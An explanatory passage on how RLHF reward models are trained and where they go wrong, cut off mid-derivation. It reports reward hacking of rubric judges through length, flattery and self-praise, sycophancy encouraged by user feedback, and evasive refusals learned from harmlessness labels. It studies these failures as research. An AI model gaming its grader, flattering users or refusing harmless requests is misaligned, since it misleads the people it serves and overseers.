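Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model fine-tuned with supervised learning. They removed the final layer, which produces a logit for each possible next token, and trained the network to output one number instead. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, to save computing and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

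The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes the last step as a familiar calculation. The network turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a long list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, of which a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

If the features are held fixed, finding the weights $\eta$ from comparisons is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The inputs are the differences between the two responses' features. In practice, training also changes the rest of the network, so the features can change too.

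For a prompt with $K$ ranked responses, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the ranking, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. The number of comparisons is $\binom{K}{2}$, or $K(K-1)/2$. Without dividing by this number, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which here is the rater's choice.

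If the model gives B a 60% chance of beating A, the loss is 0.51 when a rater chooses B and 0.92 when the rater chooses A. The gradient raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result. B's wins therefore widen the gap between the scores with a weight of 0.4, while A's wins narrow it with a weight of 0.6. When B wins 60% of the time, the two effects cancel out (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the gap stays at the log-odds of B winning.

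Raters usually judge a given pair only once, so the data doesn't show how often they would prefer one response to the other. The reward model has to estimate this from similar comparisons. If raters prefer warm agreement to gentle correction in 60% of comparisons across thousands of prompts, the model can learn to give new examples scores that reflect that rate. This lets it grade responses that no rater has seen, but it also means that any trait preferred responses tend to share can raise a score.

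The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores in the example changes nothing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons allow the scores for each prompt to be shifted by a different amount. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better response than an answer about the Great Wall that scores 1.39. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the demonstrations to zero, which fixes the general level of the scores but not the level for each prompt.

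The data determines the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores would raise the predicted chance that B beats A from 60% to 69%. The order of the responses would stay the same, so a test that only checks which response scores higher would give the same result. Doubling them would still affect the later training of the policy, which uses the size of the scores.

### What a comparison leaves out

Liu and colleagues quote a comparison from the PRISM dataset that began with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The recorded choice is equally good evidence of a preference for each of these qualities.

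More comparisons help a reward model distinguish between qualities only if those qualities vary separately. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found an example in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability generally had little to do with the prompt. The raters apparently disliked irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to questions about the environment.

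A plain choice between two options doesn't reveal which features mattered to the person choosing, and one remedy is to ask for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of choosing mushrooms. If someone says they prefer one mushroom because of its colour and shape, its weight probably matters little to them.

A comparison also leaves out how much the difference matters. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of Meta models, reports that raters marked each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Without such ratings, the Bradley–Terry score is a poor substitute because it measures how reliably raters choose one response over another. If 99% of raters choose a response over one with an obvious spelling mistake, the scores differ by 4.6. If only 60% choose a safe response over one that gives a dangerous dose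 of a medicine, because the others miss the error, the scores differ by 0.41.

Raters also cannot express a preference about something that never varies. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, which varied in tone and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, so they differed more in content and less in style. The choice of responses therefore limited what a model could learn from each dataset.

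Finally, a comparison doesn't record whether either response is good. Suppose the model gives three new answers to the Great Wall question, all of which wrongly accept that the wall is visible from the Moon. D agrees warmly and gives a width, E agrees flatly, and F adds that astronauts steer by it. The rater has to rank them, and reasonably puts D first, then E, then F. If raters prefer D to E 80% of the time, and E to F 80% of the time, then setting F to 0 gives E a score of 1.39 and D a score of 2.77. Three true answers preferred at the same rates would get the same scores. Scores from different sets can't be compared either, because each set has its own zero, so D's 2.77 doesn't make it better than the truthful A, which scored 1.39 in the earlier set.

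If A, a true answer, were among the candidates and beat D 90% of the time, it would score about 4.97 on the same scale. Raters could also judge each response separately. In their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues had raters grade quality from 1 to 7 and mark whether a response made things up or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss has no term for such marks.

The reward model can still learn from other prompts. If raters usually ranked corrections above false agreement on those prompts, the model may score a correction above D, E and F, even though no rater has seen a correction for this prompt. For this to happen, raters must have noticed the false claims on the other prompts, and the policy must sometimes have produced a true alternative. If every sampled response shares the same misconception, even perfectly informed raters can't correct it by ranking.

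### The features that raise a score

Length was the first such feature to attract much study. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers from the WebGPT system, votes on technical questions, and artificially generated conversations. The correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers then balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned was apparently that raters liked longer answers.

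A simpler test replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT questions, a policy trained this way beat the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the reward model. AI models judged the responses, and they may also have been biased towards longer answers. As Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, length can also be a sign of quality, since a longer answer often contains more information.

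Developers have since selected training data to counter this bias toward long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026). They compared an incorrect solution with a concise correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one more than twice as long. An older model did much better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

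Formatting has a similar effect. In LMArena, where visitors to a website vote between chatbot answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points, even after allowing for length. Some datasets offer more chances to learn this preference than others. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures a trait's relevance, which reflects how often it distinguishes the two responses. Structured formatting has a relevance of 0.71 in general arena data, 0.47 in a dataset called MultiPref and 0.20 in PRISM. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs as a separate bias from length.

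A confident tone also raises scores. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others direct. A good reward model would rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. In the Great Wall example, hesitant wording would lower the score of a truthful correction relative to a flat "yes".

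This bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found the direction in the network's internal representation $\phi$ that best separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the final weighted sum. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The same method reduced the length bias, but it had side effects when used to reduce the models' preference for agreeing with a mistaken user.

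Movva and colleagues looked for such features without choosing candidates in advance. They trained a small network to describe the difference between two responses using about four active features out of 32, had a language model put each feature into words, and measured how well the features predicted raters' choices. The features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. This table gives some of their results as changes in win rate, in percentage points, after adjusting for length.

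| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
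| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

These are correlations, so raters may have liked something else that tends to occur with a feature, rather than the feature itself. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, so the table can't show how often raters preferred a true response to a false one.

The reward model does learn these features, however. One trained on LMArena votes chose the right response in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. The voters had often chosen a response that fulfilled a harmful request over one that refused it. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other tests.

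Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model against a leading reward model and subtracted points for length. The responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The researchers then examined 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

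### How accurate reward models are

The simplest measure of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response a rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, and those of the held-out group 69.6%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The small gap between the training and held-out groups suggests the models had learned tastes the raters shared.

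Later benchmarks mostly use responses that their designers have reason to consider right or wrong. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues ask a reward model to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder than judging pairs, because a model that got each pair right 90% of the time, independently, would put the good response above all three others only 73% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, about 70% of them from people's real conversations with chatbots.

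The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%. It scores 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 84.6% on factual accuracy, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". So it gives its highest score to an inaccurate response in about 15% of the factual tests. The labels for those tests are imperfect, because they rely on agreement between two AI models.

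The sixth area tests questions with several correct answers, which a forced choice handles badly. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should rate them about equally. The scoring checks whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Skywork's model scores 81.2%.

Another benchmark, RM-Bench, makes the worse response look more polished to test whether a reward model can value substance over style, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). Reward models have improved quickly on this test. In the results collected by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got 42.1% of the hardest comparisons right, which is worse than chance. A newer one with 8 billion parameters got 93.5%, and 96.0% overall. A high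 score doesn't rule out other biases, though. The model that leads RewardBench 2, a close relative of this newer one, was among the five that Fein and colleagues found to penalise hedging.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy also predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the responses selected. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if the reward model and the policy descended from the same model and had been trained on similar prompts. When the two came from different starting points, even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve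 the policy.

Newer benchmarks test more than general quality. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists one for long documents, which tests whether the position of an error affects the score, and one for individual tastes, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). The second uses responses of similar overall quality that differ in how well they suit a particular user. The best model tested on it, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in each of the three subject areas. Larger models did not always score higher, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three areas.

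## Who judges the answers

A reward model predicts the choices of particular people working under particular instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Its researchers selected the contractors, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

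Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, defined as those likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked model responses. The researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question instead of hiring by demographic group, which it couldn't legally do. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average grade of 6, but made the final selection subjectively.

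The screening therefore favoured people who already ranked responses much as the researchers did. But it doesn't seem to have made the raters agree with each other more. A second group, hired from the same companies without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

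An agreement rate of 72.6% can arise in different ways. If each rater picks the more popular response 84% of the time on every pair, two raters agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a perfect reward model would predict a single rater's choice 84% of the time. If instead all raters agree on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two raters still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model could do better than 73%, roughly what InstructGPT's reward models achieved. Several ratings of each pair would help to distinguish these cases, but to save money OpenAI collected only one for most comparisons.

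Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, a rater could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The researchers explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they left the difficult decisions about when to refuse for later work.

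The evaluation instructions include a case like the Great Wall question. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response refutes the premise. By that standard, the friendly correction (A) is clearly better than the warm agreement (B). But the reward model learned from choices made under the training instructions, and under those a rater could reasonably have chosen B if it said more about the wall's width.

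Instructions to raters can also give a model habits that nobody intended. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about what can be known. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that their instruction caused such hedging.

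Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company had earlier asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response. Refusing to discuss a subject is harmless, so the model learned to be evasive. For new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness scores of the model trained on the old data fell in the later stages of its training. Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

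The people who rank responses have limited control over what the rankings reward. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that managers or clients often decide which values the raters should apply. Customers also influenced InstructGPT by supplying most of the prompts for which raters ranked responses. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

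### One score for people who disagree

Developers usually pool the comparisons from all raters and fit one score to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this does when the choices depend on something the reward model can't see, which they call hidden context. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. For $n$ responses, the Borda count of a response $y$ is its average win rate against the others:

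$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

Suppose 60% of raters like to have their beliefs confirmed and rank the Great Wall responses B, A, C, where C is the curt correction. The other 40% want the truth and rank them A, C, B. Each rater is perfectly consistent. The pooled comparisons look like this:

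| Response | Win rates | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, friendly correction | 40% against B, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| B, warm agreement | 60% against A, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| C, curt correction | 0% against A, 40% against B | 20% | 0 |

A gets the highest score, although most raters prefer B to A. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A scores highest because everyone prefers it to C and the truth-seekers rank B last.

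The result depends on which other responses the raters see. If C is replaced with E, which agrees with the user without qualification, the first group ranks the responses B, E, A and the second ranks them A, B, E. B comes first with an average win rate of 80%, compared with 40% for A and 30% for E, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In RLHF, the responses to be compared usually come from the model itself, so the kinds of responses it tends to produce can affect which group's preference prevails.

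Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the original example, the first group could pretend to like A least by ranking the responses B, C, A. A's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so B would be in first place with 60%.

Comparisons don't record how much a difference matters, so pooling them can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but students who need the grant lose a great deal if the chatbot leaves it out. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 points, but answers that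 mention it lose 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that, in general, no method can use such anonymous comparisons to rank answers by their average value. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since a small group with extreme views might want something dangerous.

Giving raters different instructions can also create hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.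 A model trained on both scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time.

Their remedy was a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The range should be wide when raters with different aims would disagree about the response. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4% for one version of the model, and that version's accuracy on helpfulness stayed about two points below the ordinary model's. The method doesn't need a record of which instruction each rater followed.

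### What the average user can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly pooled comparisons can serve the average user. They assume that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number $k$ sets how sharply choices follow values: a user who values two responses at $u$ and $v$ prefers the first with probability $\sigma(k(u-v))$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

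$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

For $k = 5$ this is about 2.5. In a population like the one the proof relies on, one special response is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth nothing to that fifth and 0.1 to the rest. The minority chooses the special response over another 99% of the time, and the majority does so 38% of the time. The special response therefore wins half its comparisons and appears tied with the others in the data, although its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08 each.

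Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but RLHF can do worse than the minimum. Without a limit on how far training may move the policy, RLHF's worst case is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, twice the minimum. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially in $k$. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, where nearly all the comparisons involve one that the policy can hardly ever produce. The fitted scores match those comparisons well but put the other two responses in the wrong order, although the policy chooses almost entirely between those two.

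An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in every case considered. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, rather than fitting a single score.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens without that mismatch. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from SFT models, and the penalty kept its policy close to an SFT model, so the exponential result has little bearing on InstructGPT. The simple tie doesn't depend on any mismatch, and it also matters for leaderboards such as LMArena, which fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to votes from people with very different needs.

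### Separate scores for different people

A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reply directly to Gölz and colleagues with an example of two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, and the two types prefer different responses. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages a value of 0.5, while one that can tell the types apart can average 1.

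Their method learns one policy that accounts for the groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. It matches the minimum distortion for every group at once, and the number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups. Small groups still need a lot of data, because only their own members' choices count. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable case because a preference for one coffee over another can't be factually wrong.

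Other methods don't need to know the groups beforehand. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the comparisons as a mixture from several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a few shared reward functions and gives each rater their own weights on them. These methods exist because, as *PEBS* (2026) puts it, a pooled reward model fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that groups may be unstable and their membership may be unclear.

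A simpler correction treats disagreement between raters as a difference in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the difference between two scores by a number for each rater, which is higher the more closely that rater's choices follow the shared scores. This works for careless raters but misdescribes people who want something different. Liu and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate the average user's preference, each group's, each person's or some compromise between them.

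With separate scores in the Great Wall example, the 60% who like to have their beliefs confirmed would get the warm agreement and be misinformed, while the rest would get the correction they prefer. Separate scores make sense for tone, length or taste in poetry, but they don't help with facts, which are the same for everyone.

### Users, principles and rubrics

Feedback can come from paid raters or from users, who can rate answers as they receive them. A language model can also judge responses using written principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a single request.

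| Judge | What the judge can see | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The request, several responses and the developer's instructions | Guesses the user's purpose; misses errors outside their knowledge |
| User | Their own purpose and the whole conversation, but often only one response | Favours agreement |
| Model with principles | The conversation, two responses and a general principle | Rewards harsh or stock phrases |
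| Model with a rubric | The request, a response and criteria for it | Overlooks what the criteria omit; gives credit for length, flattery and self-praise |

Users know what they wanted, while paid raters have to guess. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says user feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour more agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the excessive flattery of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Someone who asks how wide the Great Wall looks from the Moon can tell whether the answer is pleasant and clear, but may not notice if it is false.

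*Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and revise its own harmful responses, then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions. To compare responses, they showed a language model a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They used the model's probabilities for the two responses as the training label. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. After that, the procedure was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

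Crowdworkers rated the resulting chat models as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The test somewhat favoured the new method because it penalised evasiveness, which the older human labels had rewarded. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour by rewriting a few sentences, without collecting new labels. When the models became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage this, and the responses seemed to improve. Anyone can also read the 16 principles to see what the model is being trained to do, which isn't possible with tens of thousands of rankings.

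A model's judgements have their own faults. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it was nearly always almost certain of its choice, and training on those labels made the chat model's responses more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities in the labels to between 40% and 60%. Even so, with too much training the chat models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances, telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for.

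Rubrics are more specific. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces their use as rewards back to *Constitutional AI*, which applied the same principles to every request. A rubric for the Great Wall question might give 5 points for saying that the wall isn't visible from the Moon, 2 for its width and 1 for a friendly tone. If all three responses give the width, A gets 8 points, C gets 7 and B gets 3, so B's false answer loses even if most people like it. But if whoever writes the rubric shares the misconception and leaves out the first criterion, A and B tie with 3 points each and C gets 2.

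The judging model can also misapply a good rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and claims within a response about its own quality. Training can raise the score by increasing any of these features. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models misled the judge by writing lengthy evaluations of their own answers. In the Great Wall example, B could add a sentence saying that it has carefully corrected all misconceptions.

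*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the problem by grading responses with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. Randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on a medical test and 7% on a research test. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The stronger judge is also a language model, so this comparison would not reveal any bias it shares with the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

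### What developers use now

Large developers now combine several kinds of feedback. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI says it fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects the result, but OpenAI does not give the weights. Adding a signal can weaken the others. OpenAI believes the changes in its April update, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reduced the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

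People also judge a new model before its release. At OpenAI, staff experienced in designing model behaviour try it out, and a small number of users get early access, which lets the company compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Before the April update, these users liked the new model, but some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and later called this the wrong decision.

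Anthropic has given the model a larger role in judging. In January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with a long document, called a constitution, that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and responses and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then use this material to train later versions of Claude. People still decide what counts as a good answer, and outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology advise them, but a model makes at least some of the comparisons.

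Neither company says how many human rankings it still collects. Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the answer. For open-ended requests, *Rubric Dropout* describes grading by a model with a rubric as a standard method. This is cheaper than human ranking, but if one model judges every response, its systematic errors affect every comparison, and collecting more comparisons won't average them out. A varied group of raters reduces this risk.

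## Training against the learned score

The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A mistake in the score can therefore shape thousands of responses before anyone reads them.

### The objective

For each prompt $x$, training tries to maximise the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model:

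$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response, take the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed, then average over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

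The divergence is zero if the policy matches the reference model, and large if the policy often gives responses that the reference model hardly ever gives. The number $\beta$ controls how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller change. Notation varies between papers, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ for the inverse.

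In the Great Wall example, the reward model scored the friendly correction (A) 1.39, the warm agreement (B) 1.79 and the curt correction (C) 0. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average score is 1.23. A policy that always gave B would average 1.79, but its KL divergence from the SFT model would be $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. Subtracting $\beta$ times this divergence from the policy's average score leaves 0.59 with $\beta = 1$, which is worse than the SFT model's 1.23, and 1.49 with $\beta = 0.25$, which is better.

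According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model was trained, which prevents extreme overoptimisation. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

### One training step

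A training step begins with a prompt and a response sampled from the current policy. Suppose the policy produces B. The reward model scores it 1.79, which is 0.56 above the expected score of 1.23. This difference is called the advantage, and the parameters then change in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - \text{expected score}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is the same adjustment that supervised fine-tuning would make if someone had demonstrated B, multiplied by 0.56. If we again treat each response as a single token, a step of size 1 raises B from 0.30 to 0.44. A falls from 0.50 to 0.38 and C from 0.20 to 0.18, although A is a better response than C by the reward model's own scores.

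If the policy had produced C, the advantage would have been −1.23, and a step of the same size would have cut C to 0.05 and raised A to 0.65. Single samples can push the policy in very different directions, so training averages over many of them. A step along the average direction moves A, B and C to 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. The KL penalty does not affect this first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy matches the reference model.

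In the simplest version of the method, every token in B gets the same weight of 0.56, whether it is part of the falsehood or only a comma. Ouyang and colleagues used a second network, the value function, to estimate the expected score. They initialised it from the reward model and applied the KL penalty at each token. Because this estimate changes as the response unfolds, tokens that raise the expected score can get more credit.

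### What clipping and pretraining updates add

Sampling long responses is expensive, so PPO, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning algorithm, makes several small adjustments from each batch. After the first adjustment, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO keeps track of the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy generated it. For a token with advantage $A_t$, it maximises

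$$\min\big(\rho A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If B is one token with a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the batch stops rewarding further increases once B reaches 0.36. If C has a negative advantage, the batch stops pushing it down once it falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The next batch starts from the new probabilities.

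Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch, but over enough batches those changes can take it anywhere. The KL penalty limits how far it moves in total. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list the drawbacks of this arrangement: PPO needs fresh samples throughout training and a value function, and the choice of $\beta$ can noticeably affect the final model's behaviour.

InstructGPT's objective had one more term. After reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. They therefore mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, adding

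$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

to the objective, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of these updates. This greatly reduced the losses without making raters like the responses less. The KL charge offers only indirect protection here, because training computes it on responses to customers' prompts, and a policy can stay close to the SFT model on those while getting worse at something else.

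### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution if the policy is free to give each response any probability. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

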